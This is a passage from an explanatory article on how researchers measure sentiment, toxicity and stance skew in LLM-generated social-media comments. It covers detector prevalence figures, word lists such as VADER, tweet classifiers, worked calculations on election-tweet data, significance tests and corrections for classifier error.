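# Bias and sentiment drift in social-media comments written by language models, and how they are measured

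## What are LLM-generated comments, and what counts as a skew in them?

Generated comments are posts and replies that a large language model (LLM) writes to imitate or substitute for those of people online. Researchers use them to simulate discussions, and companies build writing tools that produce them. As a group, they differ from human comments in how cheerful or hostile they sound and in which side they take. A systematic difference of this kind is a skew. To measure a skew, researchers label generated and human comments with the same tool and compare the results. The tool is usually a pretrained classifier, a model that has already learned to sort text into classes such as positive and negative.

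### How a model writes a comment

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software randomly draws one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the comment ends. The comment depends on the model's training, the random draws and the prompt, which is the starting text.

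A prompt for a social-media reply normally contains the post or thread to answer. It may also include a persona, which describes the person the model should imitate, and example posts that show the style. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) started with a bare request for a concise reply, then added, in turn, a persona, examples of style and retrieved context. ChatGPT-4o wrote each persona from 100 of the imitated user's earlier replies. The last stage was fine-tuning, which changes the model itself by training it further on the kind of writing it should imitate.

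Base models and instruction-tuned models respond differently to the same prompt. A base model is trained only to predict text. Given a thread, it continues the text, including typos and insults, and may also generate a comment from the next commenter. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests and give answers that people rate well. It responds to "write a reply to this post" as a task to do properly. Chat assistants are instruction-tuned, and their usual style can show up in comments that should sound like someone else.

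### What people use them for

Social simulation has prompted much of the measurement. Social scientists use models as stand-ins for people and watch how they talk to one another, which makes sense only if the models talk roughly as people do. Pagan and colleagues tested that assumption by having models write replies in place of 250 users of X, 492 users of Reddit's politics forum and 59 clusters of similar accounts on Bluesky. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) provides data for the same kind of test in English and German, including real posts from X and replies that models generated from users' histories.

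Other researchers generate posts because privacy law and platform rules often stop them from sharing the ones they have collected. For Twitter, they may release only the posts' ID numbers, which a second team must use to buy the posts again, minus any that users have since deleted. In *Towards High-Fidelity Synthetic Multi-platform Social Media Datasets via Large Language Models*, Tari, Šereiva and colleagues (2025) tried to produce a shareable substitute by showing three commercial models example posts and asking for new ones similar in style, tone and content. The examples came from two datasets, one on the 2022 US midterm elections from Twitter, Facebook and Reddit, and one of posts by Dutch influencers on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Other studies they review generate comments to train classifiers that detect, for instance, cyberbullying, sarcasm or suicidal ideation, where labelled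 human examples are scarce.

Social media platforms often include a language model as a writing aid. LinkedIn, for example, has an "Enhance post" button, formerly called "Write with AI" (Spero, 2026, *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*). LinkedIn also ranks suspected AI comments lower, and its product chief reported that they got more than 20% fewer views in testing (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments*).

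Automated accounts need no human draft. Some are openly automated, such as Grok, the model that answers users in threads on X, while others pose as people. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a review of this research, covers both bots that spread COVID-19 misinformation in several languages and field experiments in which bots steered users towards legitimate news.

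### How common they are

Most current figures come from companies that sell authorship detectors, tools that estimate whether a person or a model wrote a text. GPTZero's *Scrolling through ghosts* (2026) covers 43 million distinct posts that users of the company's browser extension scanned between February and October 2026. From July to October, the detector flagged 18% of posts on five platforms as AI-generated. The rate was 42% on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X and about 5% on Reddit and YouTube.

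News coverage has made these numbers look larger than they are. *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle, bases its headline on the 42% figure. The "nearly half" reported in July in Moore (2026), *'AI writing is now a problem everywhere on social media'*, comes from a different study, by Spero for the detector company Pangram, and covers only long LinkedIn posts. Across all the posts in that study, the share was 13.8%. The reported doubling of AI text on social media during 2026 compares different sets of platforms. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated*, the 10% at the start of the year averages LinkedIn, X and Reddit, while the 19% in July also includes Facebook and YouTube. The Bloomberg story has a cleaner comparison for LinkedIn alone, where the share rose from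 about 30% in March to 42% in July.

LinkedIn has the most estimates of any platform, and they differ widely. Besides GPTZero's figure, there are Pangram's shares by post length, reproduced in The Decoder's *linkedin is the undisputed king of long form ai slop*, and a count by the detector company Originality.ai, reported in AdNews' *More than four in five LinkedIn posts now likely AI-generated* (2026). Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored nearly a million public posts to produce an academic estimate in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*.

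| Source | LinkedIn posts in the sample | Period | Share flagged as AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | Seen by users of its extension | July–October 2026 | 42% |
| The Decoder, from Pangram | Seen by users of its extension, 50–250 words | April–June 2026 | 30% |
| The Decoder, from Pangram | The same, over 250 words | April–June 2026 | 41% |
| AdNews, from Originality.ai | 5,000 public posts of at least 100 words | July 2026 | 81.2% |
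| Wu and colleagues | 995,629 public posts of at least 50 words | June 2025–February 2026 | 23.16% |

A few months' growth cannot explain a gap between 41% and 81%. Differences in detectors and samples must account for most of it, but nobody can work out each one's share from the published figures. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) independently tested several of these detectors. Pangram's produced almost no false positives or false negatives on the study's texts, while the others' results varied from case to case on short passages or disguised text. This is evidence that Pangram's labels are accurate, but not that its sample is representative, since the sample consists of whatever its users happened to scroll past.

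Wu and colleagues made a rare check for false alarms by running their detector on LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT. It put 6.56% of them in its top class, "AI-generated", compared with 23.16% of recent posts. If the same error rate holds for the recent posts, and if the detector missed nothing, the true share would be (23.16 − 6.56) / (100 − 6.56), or about 18%. Any misses would make it higher.

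The figures are much lower for comments than for posts, partly because most comments are short. Antipov (2026) reports in *Интернет мёртв, но продолжает писать посты* that GPTZero's detector flagged 38% of posts between 1,000 and 2,000 characters but only 5% of those under 300. Length does not fully explain the difference on Reddit, where Spero found that 98.1% of replies were human, while 11.6% of top-level posts were flagged as AI. The contrast remained when he compared texts of similar length. On LinkedIn, however, comments were slightly more likely than posts of equal length to be AI.

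Academic studies of Reddit agree that the share of machine-written comments is small, but this finding depends heavily on what detectors can identify. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) examined nine million long comments from 2022 to 2024 and counted only those that its detector rated at least 99% likely to be machine-written. The monthly share peaked above 8% in a forum for teenagers but never passed 1.28% in any of the discussion forums, including politics. Lowering the threshold to 95% doubled the overall estimate. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports almost identical detector scores for comments from 2021–22 and 2024–25. But the better of its two detectors was weak on comments by some newer models. Given one comment by GLM-5.2 and one by a person, it would rank the two correctly about 70% of the time, compared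 with 50% for guessing. The similar scores therefore don't rule out a fair amount of undetected machine-written text.

### Sentiment, emotion, toxicity and stance

Four properties recur in this research, and they come apart easily. Take an invented comment on a proposed bike lane:

> Another cyclist in hospital last night. I'm sick of this. How many more before they build the bike lane?

The comment's sentiment, the positive, neutral or negative feeling it expresses regardless of subject, is plainly negative. Its emotion is, more specifically, anger with some grief. Its toxicity, meaning insult, threat or abuse, is low because it attacks nobody. Its stance, the position it takes for or against a stated target, is favourable towards the bike lane but hostile towards the council.

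A comment's sentiment, toxicity and stance can each change without the others. Adding "you useless cowards" to an angry comment calling for a bike lane makes it more toxic but doesn't change what the writer wants built. Replacing the comment with "Lovely weather for cycling, and the road is fine as it is!" makes the sentiment positive but changes the stance to opposition. A finding that generated comments are more positive therefore doesn't show that they are more supportive of anything.

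### The choice of reference

A collection of comments is skewed only relative to a reference corpus, the human comments it is compared with. Suppose 40% of a model's posts are positive. Their skew is +20 percentage points compared with a forum where 20% of human posts are positive, but −20 points compared with a platform where 60% are. Real platforms also differ in tone. Tari and colleagues describe Reddit as relatively negative and Instagram as generally more positive, and they check whether generated data preserves such differences.

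The right reference depends on what the comments are for. A simulation should match the people it simulates, so Pagan and colleagues compared generated replies with human ones from the same platforms. A stand-in dataset should match the dataset it replaces. Training data doesn't have to match human comments as closely, since abuse is rare and a developer may want more of it than people actually write. For a writing tool, the natural reference is the user's own draft. If the tool turns an angry complaint into a courteous one, that is a skew regardless of the average mood on the platform.

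The person being imitated can also serve directly as the reference. In the user study in *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), nineteen Twitter users each rated 20 tweets that models had generated from their profile and 50 of their own tweets, on a scale from "Definitely not me" to "Definitely me". These ratings capture things no classifier label covers, but the sample is tiny.

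The fairest comparison for an automated account that speaks as itself is often with the people in the same thread. *@GrokSet* (2026) compares engagement this way, because a Grok reply in a quiet thread can't be fairly compared with a human reply in a viral one. Within the same conversation, Grok's posts drew 37.5% fewer direct replies and 8.3% fewer likes than human posts. It also makes sense to compare tone within a thread, because an angry thread gets angry replies from anyone.

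Two findings that seem to conflict show how much the choice of reference matters. La Cava and colleagues compared machine-written Reddit comments with other people's comments in the same type of community, and found that the machine-written ones conveyed more admiration and appreciation in all five types. Wu and colleagues compared each LinkedIn post with other posts by the same author, and found that the more AI-assisted posts were slightly less positive, by 0.4% of a standard deviation for each tenth of the detector's scale. The platforms and measures also differ, so neither result refutes the other. LinkedIn authors may already be so upbeat that a model has little to add.

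A reference corpus can also contain generated text, which is where the prevalence figures come back in. Let *m*<sub>G</sub> be the average sentiment of the generated comments under study, *m*<sub>H</sub> that of truly human ones, and *c* the share of the reference that models wrote. If those stray comments resemble the ones under study, the measured skew is

(1 − *c*) × (*m*<sub>G</sub> − *m*<sub>H</sub>).

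The loss is trivial if *c* is 2%, roughly Spero's figure for Reddit replies, but about two-fifths of the skew goes unmeasured if *c* is 42%, GPTZero's figure for LinkedIn. Researchers can avoid this by using comments from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but then they are comparing today's generated comments with human comments about different events, written in the language of earlier years.

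### Skew and drift

A skew compares two collections of comments that need not be paired, while drift compares a text with a model's rewrite of it. If *s*(*x*) is the sentiment score of a draft and *s*(*x*′) is that of the rewrite, the sentiment drift is *s*(*x*′) − *s*(*x*). Stance drift is the same difference in the position taken. Suppose a writing tool turns the bike-lane comment into "It's heartbreaking to hear about another injured cyclist. A bike lane could really help our community." The sentiment is now more positive and the stance is still favourable, but "could really help" is a weaker demand than "how many more".

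Average drift over many drafts equals the average score of the rewrites minus the average score of the drafts, so in that sense it is a skew measured against the drafts. Comparing each draft with its own rewrite also reveals changes that the average can hide. If a tool makes gloomy drafts more positive and ecstatic ones less so, the average may not move at all, although almost every user's text has changed.

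Drift over several steps occurs when a model rewrites its own output or when models reply to one another. For example, a second rewrite of the bike-lane comment might produce "Safer streets start with all of us. What would help in your area?", which no longer mentions the bike lane. The total change is the sum of the changes at each step, but multiplying the first change by the number of steps doesn't give that total, because a model that makes an angry draft much more positive may do little to a text it has already made positive. Conversations are more complicated because a reply is a new text, with no earlier draft to compare it with. Human threads also change tone as they go on, so the tenth turn of a generated conversation should be compared with the tenth turn of human conversations as well as with its own opening post.

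## How is the skew measured with pretrained classifiers?

Researchers measure a skew in five steps. They choose a reference corpus, generate comments to match it, label both collections with the same classifier, calculate the difference between the two sets of labels, and test whether chance could explain it. Tari and colleagues took most of these steps with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and published enough figures for a reader to redo the arithmetic. Their classifier labelled 26.3% of real election tweets positive, compared with 49.9% of GPT-4o's imitations. All three models are now old, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the method than for describing current models.

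### Matching the comments

In a fair comparison, the human and generated comments differ only in who wrote them. The generated comments should cover the same subjects as the human ones and be about as long, because subject and length both affect tone.

Tari and colleagues used example posts to match generated text to real posts. In their simpler prompt, they gave a model three random posts from one platform and asked for two new ones with the same content and style. For a topic-based prompt, they used software to group posts from all three platforms in a dataset (Twitter, Facebook and Reddit) by subject, then gave the model examples from one group and had it write five similar posts. This output blends the three platforms, so it should be compared with the pool of examples rather than with any single platform.

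A tighter method compares a model with one person on one occasion. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, the model gets three of a user's earlier exchanges and a new tweet, and its reply can then be compared with the one the user wrote. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, matched length instead. They sorted the human comments on each YouTube video into length bands and asked models for the same proportion in each band. Longer comments have more room for emotional words, so without this step a difference in length could be mistaken for a difference in mood.

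In some of their tests, Tripto and colleagues also gave the models a summary of what the human commenters had discussed and in what tone. This is a sensible way to get lifelike threads. But if the tone then matches, the match is partly due to the summary, and the result doesn't show how the models write without that guidance.

Cleaning the reference corpus can also hide a skew. Tripto and colleagues used popular comments from mid-2018 to mid-2019, before both ChatGPT and the pandemic. They dropped any comment that a toxicity classifier scored above 0.95, reasoning that models would be unlikely to write anything so extreme. But if models write fewer extreme comments than people do, that is itself a skew, and the filtered data can't show its full size.

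The human and generated comments need to be scored with the same tool, because different tools give different results even on identical text. Gandy (2025), in *Public Health Discussions on Social Media*, ran several tools on 5,533 YouTube comments about the opioid crisis. A human coder had marked 88% of the comments negative, while the word-list tool VADER marked 56% negative and ChatGPT 98%. Labelling human comments with ChatGPT and generated ones with VADER could therefore produce a skew of 42 percentage points even if the two sets had the same sentiment. Using one tool for both removes this problem, but it does not remove errors that the tool makes more often on one kind of text than on the other.

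### Word lists

The simplest tools look words up in a list. *VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) uses a list of about 7,500 entries, including slang, abbreviations and emoticons. Hutto and Gilbert had ten people rate each candidate entry from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), and kept those that had a nonzero average and that the raters roughly agreed on. "Okay" scores 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

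VADER adds up the scores of the listed words in a text after adjusting them for features such as negation, capital letters and exclamation marks. It then squeezes the sum *x* into a "compound" score between −1 and +1:

compound = *x* / √(*x*² + 15).

In "The new bike lane is good", only "good" is in VADER's lexicon, so *x* = 1.9 and the compound score is 0.44. Replacing "good" with "great" raises the score to 0.62. Replacing it with "not good" lowers the score to −0.34, because VADER multiplies 1.9 by −0.74.

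The cut-offs researchers use to turn scores into labels are only a convention. vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* gives 0.5 and −0.5 as typical values, which makes "The new bike lane is good" neutral. Many studies use 0.05 and −0.05, which makes it positive. A model that writes many mildly pleasant comments could therefore have a large skew with the 0.05 cut-offs and almost none with the 0.5 cut-offs. Comparing the raw scores as well avoids this problem.

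Other word lists cover more than positive and negative sentiment. Empath has about 200 ready-made categories, from violence to celebration, and counts how many of a text's words fall into each. The NRC emotion lexicon links words to eight emotions, such as anger, trust and joy. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) uses the NRC lexicon and VADER to compare models' portraits of disabled people with what Reddit users with disabilities wrote about themselves.

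Word lists take little compute, and anyone can check why a comment got its score. But they can misjudge a comment, because its meaning depends on more than its individual words. VADER still does well on tweets written by people. In Hutto and Gilbert's tests, its scores correlated with the average of 20 human raters at 0.881, almost as highly as a single rater's scores did (0.888).

### Classifiers trained on tweets

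Tari and colleagues used a classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in words missing from a text. The classifier's developers trained RoBERTa further on tweets, so that it would learn features such as hashtags and slang, and then on tweets that people had labelled by sentiment. Unlike a word list, the classifier processes the whole post at once, so "sick" can count differently in "sick of this" and "sick new bike".

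The classifier first computes a raw score *z* for each of the three labels, then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*<sub>k</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>k</sub>) / [exp(*z*<sub>pos</sub>) + exp(*z*<sub>neu</sub>) + exp(*z*<sub>neg</sub>)].

Suppose the raw scores for a post are 1.0 for positive, 0.6 for neutral and −0.5 for negative. The corresponding probabilities are 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. Tari and colleagues kept only the most probable label, so this post would count as positive, just as a post with a positive probability of 0.99 would. Averaging the probabilities would preserve the difference, but it requires the probabilities to be accurate, while counting labels requires only that the most probable label be correct.

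Emotion classifiers work the same way but with more labels. The one Tripto and colleagues used has seven: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. Emotion labels can reveal changes that sentiment labels don't show. If a language model replaces anger with sadness, the share of negative comments stays the same, but the thread reads very differently.

Toxicity classifiers usually output one number from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely a reader is to find the comment toxic. Averages of these scores can mislead because most comments score near zero. If 50 comments in a collection of 1,000 score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05, the average is 0.0925. A second collection in which every comment scores 0.0925 has the same average but no comments that readers are likely to find toxic. Researchers therefore also need the share of comments above a threshold such as 0.5, which is 5% in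 the first collection and zero in the second.

### Instruments for stance

Stance is an attitude toward a particular target, and general-purpose sentiment classifiers don't measure sentiment toward a specific target. One solution is to use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

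To score stance, a researcher writes some statements in favour of the target and some against it, and averages the embeddings of each group to get *a* and *b*. The stance score of a comment *x* is then

cos(*x*, *a*) − cos(*x*, *b*).

For the angry bike-lane comment, the two similarities might be 0.62 and 0.55, which gives a score of +0.07. Both are high because all the statements are about bike lanes. The score is the small difference between them, so the choice of example statements can easily change it.

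Measuring the similarity between two collections is no substitute for measuring their sentiment. Tari and colleagues also compared embeddings, and on election tweets GPT-4o was marginally closer to the real posts than Claude or Gemini, even though its sentiment was the furthest from theirs. The differences in similarity were tiny and did not reveal the gap in sentiment.

An LLM judge is more flexible because the researcher can describe the target and the labels in a prompt, and the model then labels each comment. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) applies this method to Chirper, a social network whose accounts are all run by language models. GPT-4o mini scored each post about humans +1, 0 or −1 for its stance towards them, and the researchers averaged the scores for each account. The accounts clustered near +1 and −1. An average near either extreme indicates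 a consistent stance, but an average near 0 could come from an account that never takes sides or from one that alternates between positive and negative stances.

The labels in such studies need checking because some measure stance rather than sentiment. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) uses "sentiment" to mean a post author's attitude to a particular AI system. An LLM judge labelled Reddit posts this way, and the researchers checked it against 150 posts labelled by hand. They had picked 50 posts from each class that an earlier version of the judge predicted, which ensured that rare classes were tested too.

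A stricter check compares the judge's errors with those of individual people. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) does this for 4,562 posts from X, each labelled by at least four people for the values it expresses, such as achievement or hedonism. The judge's ratings were 0.95 points from the human average, while a typical annotator was 1.07 points from the average of the others. That is a good result for values, but a researcher measuring stance on bike lanes would have to repeat the check for that topic.

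### Working through the election tweets

The table below gives the share of each label that Tari and colleagues found in real tweets about the 2022 US midterms and in GPT-4o's imitations. The last two columns give the difference and midpoint of each pair of shares.

| Label | Real tweets | GPT-4o | Difference (points) | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 26.3% | 49.9% | +23.6 | 38.1% |
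| Neutral | 35.4% | 26.8% | −8.6 | 31.1% |
| Negative | 38.3% | 23.3% | −15.0 | 30.8% |

Net sentiment is the percentage of tweets classified as positive minus the percentage classified as negative. It is 26.3 − 38.3 = −12.0 points for the real tweets and 49.9 − 23.3 = +26.6 points for GPT-4o's. The skew is the difference between the two, +38.6 points.

Net sentiment has a direction, which makes it easy to interpret, but it can miss a change that happens on both sides at once. If a tenth of all posts went from neutral to positive and another tenth from neutral to negative, it wouldn't move. Total variation distance catches this. It is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

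TV = ½ × (0.236 + 0.086 + 0.150) = 0.236.

The result runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the two collections have no label in common. It is also the smallest fraction of posts that would need a new label to turn one set of shares into the other, here 23.6%. If real and GPT-4o tweets were equally common, someone guessing which kind a tweet was from its sentiment label alone would be right at most (1 + 0.236) / 2, or about 62%, of the time.

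Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the gap in bits of information. It starts from entropy, which describes how unpredictable a label is:

*H*(*P*) = −Σ *p*<sub>k</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>k</sub>.

Entropy is 0 if every post has the same label, and about 1.585 bits if three labels are equally common. The divergence is the entropy of the midpoint shares *M* minus the average entropy of the two collections:

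JSD = *H*(*M*) − ½*H*(*P*) − ½*H*(*Q*).

For the tweets, *H*(*M*) is 1.578 bits, and the two collections have entropies of 1.567 and 1.499, which average 1.533. The divergence is therefore about 0.044 bits. It would be 0 for identical shares and 1 for collections with no label in common. In the guessing game, the label provides on average 0.044 bits of the one bit of information needed to identify who wrote the tweet.

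Net sentiment moved by 38.6 points, even though the divergence was only 0.044. Divergence grows roughly with the square of the differences between shares, so moderate gaps produce small values. Tripto and colleagues report divergences of 0.05 to 0.07, averaged over several classifiers of tone and style, and these shouldn't be taken for near-perfect matches either.

Cosine similarity makes differences look even smaller. For the two columns of shares, it is 0.88. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* applies it to a longer list that combines topics, emotions and sentiment, and finds a similarity of 0.97 between human replies in English and those a model wrote from a prompt. Yet the model's replies contained significantly more positive emotion. All the entries in such a list are positive, which keeps the cosine high, and similar topics can hide differences in emotion and sentiment.

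### The other platforms and the exceptions

The table below shows the skew in net sentiment for every platform and model in the study, calculated with the same subtraction. The first three rows cover election posts, and the last three cover posts by Dutch influencers. All the results come from the simpler prompt, with examples from one platform.

| Platform | Net sentiment of real posts | GPT-4o skew | Claude 3.5 Haiku skew | Gemini 2.0 Flash skew |
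|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | −7.7 | +41.7 | +38.2 | +22.1 |
| Twitter | −12.0 | +38.6 | +23.2 | +11.8 |
| Reddit | −67.4 | +20.5 | +4.2 | +10.5 |
| Instagram | +47.1 | +25.9 | +27.4 | +15.2 |
| TikTok | +25.2 | +19.8 | +15.1 | +9.1 |
| YouTube | +10.4 | +26.1 | +35.5 | +20.3 |

All eighteen skews are positive, although the models didn't always write fewer negative posts. Gemini's YouTube posts were negative 5.7% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the real ones. Its net sentiment still rose because the positive share rose much more, from 13.6% in the real posts to 36.4% in Gemini's. The neutral share fell from 83.2% to 57.9%.

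Topic-based prompting produced the clearest exceptions. In the pool of real election posts, 48.6% were negative. Claude and Gemini both raised this share to 55.2%, while GPT-4o lowered it to 42.4%. Tari and colleagues conclude that Claude and Gemini overestimate negativity in this setting, which is true of the negative share. But the positive share rose more, from 17.2% to 27.4% for Claude and 28.4% for Gemini, so net sentiment went up slightly, by 3.6 and 4.6 points. Both models halved the share of neutral posts, making the discussion more emotional in both directions.

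The apparent skew depends on the measure. Claude's topic-based election posts have almost no skew in net sentiment, but their total variation distance from the real posts is 0.168, not far below GPT-4o's 0.202. On negative share alone, the two models are skewed in opposite directions. Reporting only one of these numbers omits important information, while reporting the three original sentiment shares takes up no more space and lets readers calculate the rest.

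The group's earlier work had no such exceptions. In *Leveraging GPT for the Generation of Multi-Platform Social Media Datasets for Research*, Tari, Khan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo imitate posts from the same six platforms, using two prompts, one of which named the platform, and three randomness settings. The positive share rose in all 36 combinations of platform, prompt and setting. The negative share fell in 35 and did not change in the other. For election tweets, with the platform named and the default settings, net sentiment rose from −14.6 to +27.5.

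The skew on Twitter shrank from 42.1 points in the 2024 study to 38.6 in the 2025 study, but this doesn't establish that OpenAI's models improved, because the samples and prompts also changed, and the classifier may have too. Even among real YouTube posts, which no language model wrote, the share rated positive fell from 58.0% to 13.6%. A different classifier or mix of languages could be responsible, since the 2025 paper names a multilingual version of the classifier but links to the English one, and some of the influencers write in Dutch. Comparing real and generated posts within each study is much safer than comparing results across the two studies.

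### Could chance explain the gap?

Two random samples of human tweets would also differ a little. Tari and colleagues don't report a significance test for sentiment, but a rough one needs only the published shares. Score each positive tweet +1, each neutral one 0 and each negative one −1. If *p* and *n* are the positive and negative shares, the variance of a single score is

(*p* + *n*) − (*p* − *n*)²,

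which comes to 0.632 for the real tweets and 0.661 for GPT-4o's. The study's embedding comparison covers 968 real tweets, so assume about 1,000 on each side. The standard error of the difference in net sentiment is then √((0.632 + 0.661) / 1,000), or 3.6 points. A skew of 38.6 is more than ten times as large, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

This calculation treats every tweet as independent, but GPT-4o wrote them two at a time from the same examples. In the worst case, both tweets in each pair have the same label, and 1,000 tweets carry only as much information as 500 independent ones. The standard error then rises to 4.4 points, and the skew is still almost nine times as large.

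The test is more useful for Claude's topic-based election posts. Their skew of +3.6 points in net sentiment is about one standard error, so it could easily be noise. The share of neutral posts fell from 34.2% to 17.4%, which is almost nine standard errors under the same assumptions and too large for even batches of five to explain.

Total variation distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence need a different approach because they can't be negative. Any two samples will differ slightly, so the expected value of either measure is above zero even if the model imitates people perfectly. With three labels that are all reasonably common, chance alone produces an average divergence of about 0.007 bits for samples of 100, and 0.0007 for samples of 1,000. GPT-4o's 0.044 is far above both, but the same value from a thread of 20 comments could easily arise by chance. Researchers can check for this with a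 permutation test. They shuffle the real and generated posts together, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes and compute the divergence. After thousands of repetitions, the *p*-value is the fraction of random splits with a divergence at least as large as the observed one.

Tripto and colleagues calculated their measures separately for each video, then used paired *t*-tests to compare ways of generating comments on the same videos. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes variation between videos, such as the grim comments that a news story about a disaster draws whichever method is used. With thousands of videos, though, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so judging whether a difference matters requires looking at its size. On one measure of similarity in meaning, they found a significant difference between two methods whose scores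 both round to 0.02.

### Comparing a text with its own rewrite

When a model rewrites drafts, each rewrite can be compared with its own draft. The simplest paired measure is the mean shift, which is the average change in score from draft to rewrite. Pairing doesn't change this estimate but usually makes it more precise. The variance of the individual shifts is the variance of the draft scores plus that of the rewrite scores, minus twice their covariance. If angrier drafts tend to become angrier rewrites, the covariance is positive, and the researcher needs fewer drafts to detect a given shift.

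A transition matrix shows what the average leaves out. Each row is a label before rewriting and each column a label after it. In this invented example, a writing tool has rewritten 100 comments:

| Draft | Rewrite negative | Rewrite neutral | Rewrite positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 10 | 15 | 5 | 30 |
| Neutral | 15 | 20 | 5 | 40 |
| Positive | 5 | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |

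The totals are the same before and after, with 30 negative comments, 40 neutral and 30 positive, so net sentiment is unchanged and both total variation distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence are zero. Yet only the 50 comments on the diagonal kept their label. Of the 30 people who wrote something negative, 15 got a neutral comment back and 5 a positive one. The tool could satisfy a researcher who needs a realistic collection, but it fails the half of its users whose comments changed sentiment.

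Dividing each row by its total gives transition probabilities. In the example, a negative draft has a 1/3 chance of staying negative, 1/2 of becoming neutral and 1/6 of becoming positive. Some labels change even when the tone doesn't, because a comma can flip the label of a draft on the border between two classes. Running the same classifier on rewrites that only correct spelling gives a baseline for how often this happens.

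Two methods for detecting machine-written text judge authorship by how much a text's sentiment shifts when a model rewrites it. *DSIPA* (2026) has the model rewrite the text in a neutral tone. Human texts usually shift more than generated ones, and *Model-Agnostic Sentiment Distribution Stability Analysis for Robust LLM-Generated Texts Detection* (2025) relies on the same pattern. Tests of drift in a tool meant for people should therefore use drafts written by people. Generated drafts are easier to obtain, but testing on them would probably underestimate how much the tool changes sentiment.

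Experiments often run each draft through several prompts, and then the rewrites aren't independent. A regression with random effects deals with this. If *d*<sub>ij</sub> is the shift when a model rewrites draft *i* under prompt *j*, the model is

*d*<sub>ij</sub> = β + *u*<sub>i</sub> + *v*<sub>j</sub> + *e*<sub>ij</sub>.

β is the average shift, which is what the researcher wants to know. The random effect *u*<sub>i</sub> captures how much more or less draft *i* shifts than the average draft, *v*<sub>j</sub> does the same for prompt *j*, and *e*<sub>ij</sub> is whatever remains. The researcher can add other terms, for example to find out whether negative drafts shift more than positive ones. With stance scores in place of sentiment scores, the same equation measures stance drift.

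Suppose 200 drafts go through five prompts each, for 1,000 rewrites. Let the standard deviations be 0.3 for drafts, 0.1 for prompts and 0.3 for the remainder. The squared standard error of β is

0.09/200 + 0.01/5 + 0.09/1,000 = 0.00254,

so the standard error is about 0.050. Treating the 1,000 rewrites as independent would give 0.014, which is much too confident. Most of the uncertainty comes from the middle term, although the prompts vary less than the drafts do, because there are only five of them. Another thousand drafts would barely help, while fifteen more prompts would cut the standard error by more than a third, to about 0.031.

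## When do the classifiers mislead?

Even when a significance test shows that chance doesn't explain a gap between two sets of labels, the comments themselves may not differ, because the classifier may make more mistakes on one set of comments than on the other.

### A skew that isn't there

Suppose 40% of the comments in each of two collections are truly negative. People wrote the first collection, which is full of slang and sarcasm, and the classifier's true-positive rate (TPR), the share of negative comments it recognises, is only 70%. A model wrote the second in plainer language, and the TPR is 90%. In both collections, the classifier mislabels 10% of the remaining comments as negative, which is its false-positive rate (FPR).

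| | Human comments | Generated comments |
|---|---|---|
| Truly negative | 40% | 40% |
| Negative and recognised | 0.7 × 40% = 28% | 0.9 × 40% = 36% |
| False alarms | 0.1 × 60% = 6% | 0.1 × 60% = 6% |
| Reported as negative | 34% | 42% |

The generated comments appear 8 points more negative, although the two collections are equally negative. With 1,000 comments in each, the standard error of the gap is about 2 points, so the result would look highly significant.

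If θ is the true share and *q* the reported one, then *q* = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR. Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (*q* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the human comments this is (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.40, and for the generated ones (0.42 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.40, so the gap disappears. Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to correct disease counts from imperfect tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula assumes the classifier does better than guessing, meaning that the TPR exceeds the FPR.

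If a classifier has the same error rates on both collections, it can't create a gap, but it shrinks a real one to TPR − FPR times its true size. With a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 10%, a true gap of 20 points would show up as 12.

To use the correction, researchers must draw random comments from each collection and have people label them without knowing which are generated. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a variance formula for calculating how many hand labels are needed. If the classifier has labelled so many comments that their number hardly matters, about 315 hand labels per collection would give the corrected gap in the example a margin of error of ±8 points, and about 1,260 would give ±4 points. Ignoring the classifier and comparing the hand labels directly would take fewer, about 288 per collection for ±8 points. Better ways to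 combine the two kinds of label need roughly half as many, as explained below.

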